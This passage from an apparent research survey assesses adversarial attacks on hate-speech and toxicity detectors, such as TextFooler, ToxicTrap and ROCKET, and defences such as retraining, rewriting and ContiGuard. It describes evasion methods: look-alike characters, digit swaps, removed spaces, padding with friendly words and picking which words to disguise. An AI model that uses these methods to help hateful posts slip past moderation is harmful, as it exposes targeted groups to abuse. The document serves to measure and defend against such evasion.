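| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

A reader can calculate every rate from this table: m is 200/1,000 or 20%, s is 240/800 or 30%, r is 20/200 or 10%, and f is 420/1,000 or 42%. A paper on evasion should give these counts along with the following details:

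- where the seed texts came from, who labelled them hateful, and whether the researchers used a detector to select them
- whether the attack altered texts that the detector already missed
- the threshold, and whether the detector's "offensive" class counts as flagged
- the detector's version, or the dates on which the researchers scored the original and altered texts
- how many texts received no score, listed separately from successes and failures
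- the success rate on texts that every detector caught at the start, if the paper compares detectors
- the number of queries for all attempts, including those that failed
- how often the detector flagged acceptable texts, both in their original form and after the same kinds of alteration
- how many of the altered texts people checked, and how many they still judged hateful and readable

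## Whether altered text is still hateful and resembles what people write

A published success rate can be too high even if the detector caught every seed text before the attack. If an alteration removes the abuse and the detector then lets the text through, the detector is right, but the usual count still includes it as an evasion. In one example that Zhu and colleagues give from the altered comments they collected for TaeBench, an attack changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The altered comment no longer insults the politicians, so someone who wanted to insult them would have no reason to write it.

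### Why similarity checks miss reversed meanings

TextFooler and ToxicTrap both compare sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which represents each sentence as a vector. Each attack accepts a change if the vectors of the original and altered sentences point in nearly the same direction.

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov trace the problem to how such encoders learn. USE learns partly by predicting a sentence from its neighbours, and BERT learns by predicting hidden words. As with ordinary word vectors, opposites end up close together because they occur in similar sentences. In their example, USE gave "This movie is so good" a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so it rated the opposite as slightly closer than a clumsy synonym.

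ToxicTrap's minimum similarity of 0.84 would not have stopped the reversal. It uses the angle θ between the two vectors, in degrees:

similarity = 1 − θ/180

A cosine of 0.90 means an angle of about 26 degrees and a similarity of 0.86, so "bad" would pass.

The check is also weak because so little of the text changes. Chiang and Lee (2022) report in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that TextFooler compares only the replaced word and seven words on either side. If it has replaced one word, 14 of those 15 words are identical in both versions.

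TextFooler's other safeguard, word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, does work against antonyms. Chiang and Lee looked up 30 candidates for each replaced word and found no antonyms. But on average, only about one of the 30 was a synonym according to WordNet, and 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Some of the 27 may still be usable, since WordNet doesn't list every substitute a reader would accept.

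Chiang and Lee also examined 26,600 word replacements made in news texts by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

### Stricter limits on meaning

Morris and colleagues compared the automatic checks with human judgement. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that an alteration preserved the meaning of a review. They avoided asking whether the two texts were "similar", because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ. They proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28, and those from an earlier attack that used a genetic search averaged 2.70.

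They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. The minimum cosine became 0.9 for a replaced word and 0.98 for the sentence, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack now usually failed:

| Texts | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
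| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

In the last two datasets, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The limit on individual words mattered most. Removing it brought success on the three sets of reviews back up to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker changed success by about one point.

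The falls of 71 to 88 points don't mean that this share of the original alterations was invalid, because a strict limit also rejects alterations that people would accept. The test did not include hate speech, where the whole message may depend on a single insult.

### Ratings of hateful and offensive tweets

Herel and colleagues asked five native or near-native speakers to compare tweets with the versions TextFooler had altered. The raters scored from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the two meanings were similar, and a pair with an average of 2.5 or more counted as having the same meaning. They judged 100 pairs for each combination of tweet dataset and encoder. Herel and colleagues then used the share of pairs that passed to correct the success rate.

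| Tweets | Encoder | Reported success | Pairs with the same meaning | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech task | USE | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Hate-speech task | BERTScore | 65.8% | 57% | 37.5% |
| Hate-speech task | SPE | 65.6% | 70% | 45.9% |
| Offensive-language task | USE | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Offensive-language task | BERTScore | 64.2% | 29% | 18.6% |
| Offensive-language task | SPE | 68.3% | 45% | 30.7% |

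The shares of pairs with the same meaning can be calculated from the two success rates. The 39% comes from only 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about ten points, and the corrected rate for USE on the hate-speech task could be from 20% to 34%.

Herel and colleagues' own encoder, SPE, averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled texts. In those texts, "good" and "bad" tend to go with different labels, and SPE gave the reversed film sentence a cosine similarity of only 0.63. TextFooler had a lower reported success rate with SPE than with USE but produced more usable texts. The same happened when the HateBench attacks were not allowed to change the names of groups.

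In the same experiment, the stricter limits removed about nine in ten of the usable alterations along with the bad ones. With USE, the stricter version of TextFooler succeeded on 2.6% of the hate-speech tweets, or 2.4% after human rating, compared with 27.0% for the ordinary version.

Herel and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, so the 27.0% may include harmless tweets that the detector began to flag. It is therefore not the share of hateful tweets that evaded detection. The detector was also trained to recognise offensive language, not hate speech in particular.

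Their raters judged whether the altered post was similar to the original, not whether it was still hateful. They may reject a pair because an insult was replaced with one that means something different, although the post is still abusive. They may also accept a pair in which "people" replaces the name of a religious group, although the post no longer attacks that group.

### How much of TaeBench was still toxic

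Zhu and colleagues checked whether altered texts were toxic. They ran 25 versions of six attacks on Wikipedia comments and tweets, which produced 936,742 texts that fooled their own detectors, and then filtered these in four steps. At each stage, three people judged a random sample of 200 texts, and a fourth settled disagreements.

| Step | Texts removed | Texts left | Still toxic, human-checked sample |
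|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 936,742 | 88.5% |
| Duplicates | 461,494 | 475,248 | 88.8% |
| Poor grammar | 50,200 | 425,048 | 88.7% |
| Unnatural text | 23,266 | 401,782 | 88.0% |
| Text classed as non-toxic | 137,110 | 264,672 | 94.2% |

About one in nine of the attacks' original successes was therefore not toxic. Zhu and colleagues kept only 28% of the texts, but more than two-thirds of those they removed were exact duplicates, which are common when similar attacks start from the same comment. The later filters kept 56% of the unique texts.

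Even the remaining loss overstates how many texts were non-toxic. The last filter removed about a third of the texts that reached it, although people had judged only 12% of a sample from that stage non-toxic. If the sample results hold for the whole collection, about 353,000 toxic texts entered this filter and 249,000 came out, so about 104,000 of the texts it removed, or three-quarters, were probably still toxic. The filter kept a text only if two models classed it as toxic, and one of them was only 76% accurate.

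The 88.5% is thus a better guide to validity than the 28%. It is far above the 39% that passed in Herel and colleagues' test, partly because the two tests used different criteria, and a comment can change its meaning and still be toxic. TaeBench also includes misspellings, which usually leave the insult in place. Its definition of toxicity covers threats and sexual material as well as hate, so a racist comment that lost its racism but kept a threat would still pass.

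Raters also disagree with the original labels of unaltered texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label for 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered reviews. This makes a figure such as TaeBench's 88.5% hard to interpret without the same raters' verdicts on the original comments.

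People gave the expected label to 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, close to the rate for unaltered reviews, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take their substitutes from masked language models. TextFooler thus usually preserved a review's sentiment, even though Morris and colleagues' raters were unsure that it preserved the meaning. A small change of meaning doesn't matter to someone evading a hate-speech detector, as long as the post still attacks the same people.

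### Which words people would disguise

An altered text can be valid without resembling anything a person would post. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked three graduates who were active on social media to imagine trying to get hateful posts past a detector. For each of 100 hateful tweets from the Davidson collection, they chose three words to disguise, in order of priority. Their choices agreed well, scoring 0.64 on gamma, another measure that corrects for chance.

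Aggarwal and Zesch turned the choices into a ranked word list, then used it to disguise one word per post in a test set. They tried 12 kinds of disguise on 12 detectors and compared the list with other ways of choosing words:

| Words disguised | Average relative fall in F1 for hate |
|---|---|
| All words of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word from the people's list | 13% |
| One word from a list derived from a trained detector | 13% |
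| One word from published lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

People who saw no scores picked words that weakened detection as much as those taken from inside a detector. But that detector was a single neural network, so a separate list for each of the 12 detectors might have worked better. The averages also include alternating capital letters, which had almost no effect because most of the detectors converted text to lower case.

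Software altered the words that the graduates chose. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) instead collected spellings that people had used online. They argue that alterations made by algorithms don't capture all the traits of human ones, and report that the alterations in their dataset differ from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier collections.

People also checked the alterations in *NoisyHate*. Tests on it can show how a detector handles spellings that people have used, but not how often such spellings get posts past a platform's own detector.

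### Whether a disguise has to go unnoticed

Many attacks try to make their changes hard to notice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that this is the wrong priority for security research. Someone posting hate speech wants to get past the detector and convey the message, so Chen and colleagues rank evasion, preserved meaning and few queries above small changes and fluent language. They give examples from Chinese social media in which the disguise is obvious but readers can still understand the post.

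They also tested attacks with access only to the detector's decisions. For each attack, three people rated how fully the abusive meaning had survived in 100 toxic texts, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully).

| Attack | Success, tweets | Success, Wikipedia comments | Meaning preserved (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 40.4% | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, milder setting | 56.4% | 35.9% | 1.45 |
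| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 57.6% | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 64.2% | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack, which replaces words, got more than half the tweets past the detector but removed most of the abuse. ROCKET, Chen and colleagues' own attack, which combines simple character changes with added friendly words, kept nearly all of it.

The abuse survived ROCKET's changes, but the attack's score doesn't reflect whether the altered texts resemble real tweets, because raters only had to decide whether the abuse was still there. On toxic texts, ROCKET was set to add 180 copies of one friendly word. This lengthened tweets averaging 14 words by more than 1,000 characters, which put them over the 280-character limit of an ordinary tweet.

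Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, want altered texts to be natural as well as valid. Their participants judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, which the researchers consider a failure of the attacks. They left out character changes because people notice them easily.

That standard suits a phishing email, which fails if the recipient becomes suspicious. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news also work better when they read naturally. A hateful post doesn't need its readers' trust, so naturalness matters mainly because moderators may notice odd text or platforms may easily filter it.

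A test of evasion should require altered posts to be hateful and readable, and report separately whether they look natural. Zhu and colleagues' definition of natural text suits social media because it accepts anything a person might plausibly have written, including internet slang and spelling. About 80% of the unfiltered TaeBench sample met this definition.

### Correcting the success rate

Let *v* be the share of an attack's successful alterations that are valid, meaning that people still judge them hateful and readable. If *s* covers only texts that the detector caught before the attack, then

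corrected success rate = s × v

Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 hateful posts, and an attack gets 400 of those 800 past it, so *s* is 50%. Raters read a random sample of 100 of the 400 and find 70 still hateful and readable, so *v* is 70%. The corrected success rate is 35%, or about 280 posts. If the attacker leaves the other 200 posts unaltered, the share of the original 1,000 that gets through with the abuse intact is

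m + (1 − m)sv = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 48%

Without the check on validity, it would appear to be 60%.

The calculation works only if the raters' sample comes from the same successes that *s* counts. Multiplying ToxicTrap's 99.3% by TaeBench's 88.5% would be a mistake, because the second figure pools several attacks and detectors. Sample size also affects the precision of the corrected rate. With 70 valid texts out of 100, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 40%.

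Raters should judge the altered posts without seeing the originals, because seeing an original might lead them to read abuse into an altered post that no longer contains it. They should also judge the originals separately. If they find that an original was never hateful, researchers should leave it out of both *s* and *v*, or the attack will seem to have removed abuse that wasn't there.

The corrected rate measures how well the software's attack worked, and a person might do better. TextFooler stops once it finds a version that passes its own checks, even if the insult is gone. A person would notice and try another word. In Herel and colleagues' test on hate-speech tweets, a better encoder alone raised the corrected rate from 27.0% to 45.9%, so a low rate may reflect a poor search rather than a robust detector.

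## Defences and how their gains are measured

A platform can undo an alteration before the post reaches its detector, or it can use a detector that the alteration affects less. Either defence can lower an attack's success rate without improving moderation, for example if the detector also starts to flag harmless posts that contain typing errors.

### Undoing the alteration

A cleaning step can replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, delete zero-width characters and turn digits back into letters. Such rules need little computation and work with any detector, but they cover only the alterations their developers thought of and can damage ordinary text. A rule that turns every 0 into an o repairs "bl0ckhead" but changes "10 biscuits" to "1o biscuits", so it should apply only inside words. A rule that converts Cyrillic letters would garble Russian posts unless it skipped words written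 entirely in Cyrillic.

Spaces are harder to restore because the program has to guess where words begin and end. The segmenter Rusert and colleagues added recovered about half the loss in their test. Character-based detectors can more simply remove all spaces from the training texts and incoming posts, so that "you are a block head" and "youareablockhead" become the same string. When Gröndahl and colleagues did this, F1 fell by at most 0.03 from its level on unaltered text, whether the attacker had added or removed spaces.

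Running a spell checker on the texts with swapped letters raised the F1 of the two character-based detectors from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.68, and that of the LSTM from 0.40 to 0.67. But the F1 of the detector trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, well short of its original 0.69. Its vocabulary was small, so some of the corrected words may have been missing from it too.

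Spelling correction can't help against synonyms, and Chai and colleagues add that it also fails when the attacker rephrases the whole sentence.

### Retraining on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the detector's training data. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled each training set by adding altered copies of both hateful and acceptable texts. The table shows F1 for the hateful class on altered text after retraining, with the change from before retraining in brackets.

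| Detector and training data | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.71 (+0.11) | 0.74 (+0.13) | 0.71 (−0.04) | 0.75 (+0.21) | 0.68 (+0.20) | 0.67 (+0.20) |
| Simple neural network, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.71 (+0.16) | 0.73 (+0.14) | 0.71 (−0.04) | 0.76 (+0.20) | 0.72 (+0.22) | 0.67 (+0.19) |
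| CNN+GRU, words (hateful tweets against all others) | 0.43 | 0.35 (+0.04) | 0.33 (+0.33) | 0.34 (+0.30) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.38 (+0.34) | 0.27 (+0.26) |
| CNN+GRU, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.67 (+0.40) | 0.77 (+0.68) | 0.66 (+0.23) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.75 (+0.11) | 0.74 (+0.24) |
| CNN+GRU, words (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.61 (+0.38) | 0.76 (+0.73) | 0.63 (+0.55) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.70 (+0.52) | 0.64 (+0.50) |
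| LSTM, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.66 (+0.26) | 0.71 (+0.52) | 0.64 (+0.22) | 0.02 (+0.02) | 0.68 (+0.41) | 0.69 (+0.54) |
| Logistic regression, words (three classes of tweets) | 0.50 | 0.42 (+0.12) | 0.48 (+0.44) | 0.44 (+0.26) | 0.02 (+0.01) | 0.44 (−0.04) | 0.30 (−0.15) |

Except where spaces were removed, retraining brought all but two of the scores to within 0.10 of the detector's score on unaltered text. It worked best against replacing letters with digits, because the replacements are fixed and the detector has only one new spelling of each word to learn. Swapping two inner letters of "blockhead" can produce 21 spellings, and a training set will contain only some of them.

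Removing the spaces turns each post into a single word. Retraining a word-based detector on "youareablockhead" adds that string to its vocabulary, but this would help only if someone posted exactly the same text again, since "youaresuchablockhead" is still an unknown word. A character-based detector finds "loc" and "ock" in both strings, and retraining also adds character sequences that cross the old word boundaries, such as "abl". Subword models should also benefit from retraining, since they don't treat the string as one word.

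The two exceptions were detectors trained on the Davidson tweets, in tests that added non-hateful words. Only about 6% of those tweets are hateful, so retraining probably strengthened the detectors' association between the added words and the other classes. The three-class detector did worse after retraining.

Because the test altered only hateful texts, these scores don't reflect how often a retrained detector would flag an acceptable post with swapped letters.

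### ToxicTrap with the initial misses counted

Bespalov and colleagues retrained their detectors on texts that ToxicTrap had altered, then ran the attack again on the retrained detectors. This is a harder test than reusing the old altered texts, because the attack can find new weaknesses. The attack's success rate against the tweet detector fell from 72% to 11%, but the comment detectors improved much less.

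The table combines the success rates (*s*) with the initial miss rates (*m*) to give the final miss rates (*f*), assuming that retraining left *m* unchanged.

| Detector | *m* | *s* before → after | *f* before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or benign | 40% | 99.3% → 60.3% | 99.6% → 76.3% |
| Comments, several labels | 35% | 98.8% → 71.7% | 99.2% → 81.5% |
| Tweets, three classes | 3% | 72.2% → 11.2% | 73.2% → 14.2% |

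If *m*, the miss rate on unaltered texts, stays the same, the final miss rate falls by 1 − *m* times the fall in the success rate. For tweets, a 61-point fall in the success rate lowers the final miss rate by 59 percentage points. For the first comment detector, a 39-point fall lowers it by only 23 points, because the detector already missed 40% of toxic comments before they were altered, and retraining on altered texts doesn't help it catch those.

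In a second version, Bespalov and colleagues retrained the tweet detector on texts altered by five other attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. ToxicTrap's success rate then fell to 6%. The detector had never trained on ToxicTrap's own output, but one of the five attacks, like ToxicTrap, combines character changes with substitutes from the same word vectors.

This version lowered the detector's recall on unaltered tweets from 0.71 to 0.64. That figure is an average over the hateful, offensive and benign classes, so it doesn't give the new *m*. A fall of 0.07 in the average could come from a fall of 0.21 in one class. If the detector now labelled another 21% of offensive tweets benign, *m* would be about 23% and *f* about 27%. The final miss rate would then have fallen by 46 percentage points, while the success rate fell by 66.

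If the fall came from the benign class instead, *m* would stay at 3% and *f* would be 9%, but the detector would wrongly flag another 21% of benign tweets. The version with the lower success rate may therefore be the worse detector. Once its *m* exceeds about 9%, more toxic tweets end up getting past it than past the detector retrained on ToxicTrap alone.

### When a detector learns that altered means toxic

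The altered texts used in the ToxicTrap retraining were all toxic. A detector can fit such training data partly by learning that odd wording is a sign of toxicity. To test for this in TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues also altered benign comments until their own detectors flagged them, then measured how retraining affected a DistilBERT detector's errors on altered toxic and altered benign comments.

| Added to the ordinary training comments | F1, ordinary comments | Missed, altered toxic | Flagged, altered benign |
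|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4% | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| Altered toxic texts | 80.4% | 14.6% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus altered benign texts | 81.9% | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| The same, with the benign texts repeated to balance the toxic ones | 82.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% |

Retraining on altered toxic texts cut the miss rate from 75% to about 15%, but it raised the false positive rate on altered benign texts from 56% to 75%. F1 on ordinary comments barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score wouldn't have noticed the rise in false positives. Balancing altered toxic and altered benign texts in the retraining data removed that rise and kept most of the reduction in misses.

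Repeating the altered benign comments balanced the training data. It included only about 1,500 of them, against nearly 198,000 altered toxic comments, so each benign comment would have had to appear about 130 times. More varied benign examples might have lowered the 53% further. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary typos, because Zhu and colleagues had selected alterations that fooled a detector.

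Retraining lowered Detoxify's miss rate from 54% to 23%. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 23%, then fell to 4.0% with balanced data. These false-positive rates fit a total of 126 texts, the number of altered benign tweets in the test set, but not 1,575, the number of altered benign comments. If the total was 126, the 4.0% would be only five tweets.

Zhu and colleagues measured the retrained detectors' miss rates on a fixed set of altered texts, produced by the same attacks as the training examples. Unlike Bespalov and colleagues, they did not attack the detectors again after retraining.

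### Switching off part of a detector

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried a defence that needs no retraining. They looked for the attention heads that contributed most to an attack's success and set the output of the two most harmful heads to zero. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that determine which other tokens each token draws on.

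On Jigsaw's comments, switching off selected attention heads let BERT correctly classify 66% of the altered texts that had fooled it, and RoBERTa 73%. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell by at most 0.6 points. Retraining on altered texts recovered 66% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa but lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by 6 and 11 points, so switching off the heads looks like the better choice.

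These numbers are misleading evidence about evasion. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments attacked were toxic, and BERT misclassified 5,026 comments after they were altered. At least 88% of the successful attacks therefore made BERT flag a harmless comment. A detector can correct such errors just by flagging fewer comments.

A further test suggests that this is what happened. Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic comments in an unaltered test set. Switching off the two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the model missed about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. The two effects nearly cancel out when 8% of comments are toxic, which explains the small loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. With this defence, many toxic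 comments would get through without any alteration.

### Rewriting the post and combining detectors

An altered text often depends on one exact wording. Chai and colleagues built a framework around this weakness in December 2025. A language model rewrites the incoming post N times without changing its meaning, and the detector scores every version. The framework then averages the scores:

p̄ = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

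Here p₀ is the score of the post as written. The invented word-based detector gives "you are a blocjhead" a score of 0.12. If the language model produces three versions that contain "blockhead", each scoring 0.88, the average of the four scores is 0.69 and the detector flags the post at a threshold of 0.5. If the model instead softens the insult to "you are being silly", the average stays at 0.12.

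Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

In this formula, σ² is the variance of a single version's score and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If both σ and δ are 0.2, nine rewrites guarantee at least 90%. But the variance shrinks this quickly only if the errors on different versions are unrelated, and versions of one post from the same language model probably share some errors. The expected score must also be on the correct side of the threshold. If a detector misses a message however it is worded, more rewrites make the miss more certain, so the framework doesn't reliably reduce *m*.

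The full system combines five detectors built on BERT and similar models. It gives less weight to versions of a text on which the detectors disagree, and to detectors whose scores vary widely between versions. A small neural network refines these weights. Training alternates between this network and the detectors, using altered texts for both.

The main results are for tweets that may contain rumours, not for hate speech. The most effective of four attacks succeeded against plain BERT 75.0% of the time. Rewriting lowered this to 31.9%, and rewriting with five detectors lowered it to 19.7%. An attack that the full system hadn't trained on succeeded 13.2% of the time. Including tweets that it misclassified before the attack, the system was wrong on 17% of the test set.

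Combining detectors contributed most of the gain. Attack success was 30.7% when BERT was the only detector in the otherwise complete system, and 16.8% when the training on altered texts was left out instead. Chai and colleagues also tested the system on hate speech, but on only 100 texts. The system also needs a lot of computation, since ten rewrites and five detectors would mean 55 scores for every post, in addition to running the language model.

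### Updating a detector as disguises change

Retraining a detector on one kind of alteration may not help it catch others. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT detectors on one kind of alteration at a time and found that many did no better than chance on other kinds. Their method, also called ContiGuard, updates a detector each time a new alteration appears.

For each post, a language model writes down a possible original meaning and any signs of toxicity. The detector turns the post and these notes into vectors x and a, then combines them:

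v = (x + w × a) / (1 + w)

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the two vectors differ. To avoid forgetting earlier alterations during an update, the detector keeps a few old examples and learns to represent them much as it did before. Training also discourages it from using features that push a text towards both classes at once.

Kang and colleagues altered Jigsaw's comments in nine ways, including repeated letters, look-alikes, abbreviations and distracting text. After training on all nine in turn, the detector ContiGuard had an average accuracy of 86.5%, against 64.7% for Perspective and 62.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. That training gave ContiGuard an advantage in the comparison. On unaltered comments, the reported losses in accuracy imply scores of about 89% for ContiGuard and 87% for Perspective, so nearly all of ContiGuard's lead over Perspective comes from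 altered text. Accuracy doesn't separate missed toxic comments from false positives.

Simpler training methods provide a fairer comparison:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on each alteration in turn, without safeguards against forgetting | 78.3% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |
| Training on all nine alterations together | 85.9% |
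| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

The language model's notes added 4.5 points, more than any other part of the design. But an ordinary detector trained on all nine alterations together did almost as well, so a platform that keeps its old training data may gain little from the more complicated method.

Without the language model, ContiGuard can process about 220 texts per second, and it still did well on *NoisyHate*'s human-written alterations. Its accuracy there was highest when Kang and colleagues used only 20% to 60% of their artificial training data. They suggest that people's alterations are milder than the artificial ones, so training heavily on extreme examples can make a detector less suited to real posts.

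### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can choose an alteration that it doesn't handle. Gröndahl and colleagues already listed avoiding automatic correction as one of the attacker's aims when misspelling words. An attacker can also switch to synonyms if a platform converts look-alike characters back to ordinary letters, or take synonyms from a different source if the platform has retrained its detector on one.

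Few of these tests allow for attackers who adapt to the defence. Bespalov and colleagues came closest by attacking the retrained detectors again, but they used the same greedy search. Beam search had raised the success rate against the original tweet detector from 72% to 90%, so it might also raise the 11% rate against the retrained one. Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know how the detector works, yet they describe a single altered test set for comparing all the defences, which suggests that the attack wasn't tailored to their own defence.

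A defence can still help by making evasion harder. Against the retrained detector, ToxicTrap needed 75 queries per tweet, up from 48, and changed 33% of the words instead of 19%. More queries put a live account at greater risk, and changing a third of a tweet's words makes it more likely to lose its abusive meaning.

Updating a detector also takes time. ContiGuard can train on a new alteration in nine minutes with a fifth of the usual data, but someone first has to notice it and label about 500 examples. Posts that use the alteration may go undetected in the meantime.

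### People whose ordinary spelling looks altered

Many people write in ways that resemble evasion, such as using dialect spellings, mixing alphabets, making mistakes in a second language or stretching words for emphasis. A spell checker could turn the surname Dunse into "dunce", and a detector retrained only on altered toxic texts may treat any unfamiliar spelling as a sign of toxicity. Detectors trained on common tweet collections are already biased against African-American English, and such a defence could worsen that bias.

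Because hateful posts are rare, even a small increase in the false positive rate can outweigh a defence's benefit. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 290 of them hateful, and 10% of both hateful and acceptable posts contain unusual spelling. If a defence raises the false positive rate on unusually spelt acceptable posts from 5% to 10%, it wrongly flags about 500 more posts. It can catch at most 29 more hateful posts with unusual spelling, even if the detector previously missed them all.

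None of the defence studies here reports false positives by the writer's dialect or first language. Chai and colleagues say they did not consider fairness. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared results by the group a text was about, not by who wrote it. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, switching off two heads recovered less than 10 points of accuracy on altered statements about Chinese people and more than 40 on those about Native Americans. These differences are rough because there were only around 50 altered statements per group.

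The altered benign texts in TaeBench don't fill this gap, because software produced them by searching for a detector's mistakes. A developer would need acceptable posts from people who write in these ways, both to balance the training data and to measure how many of them the finished detector flags.
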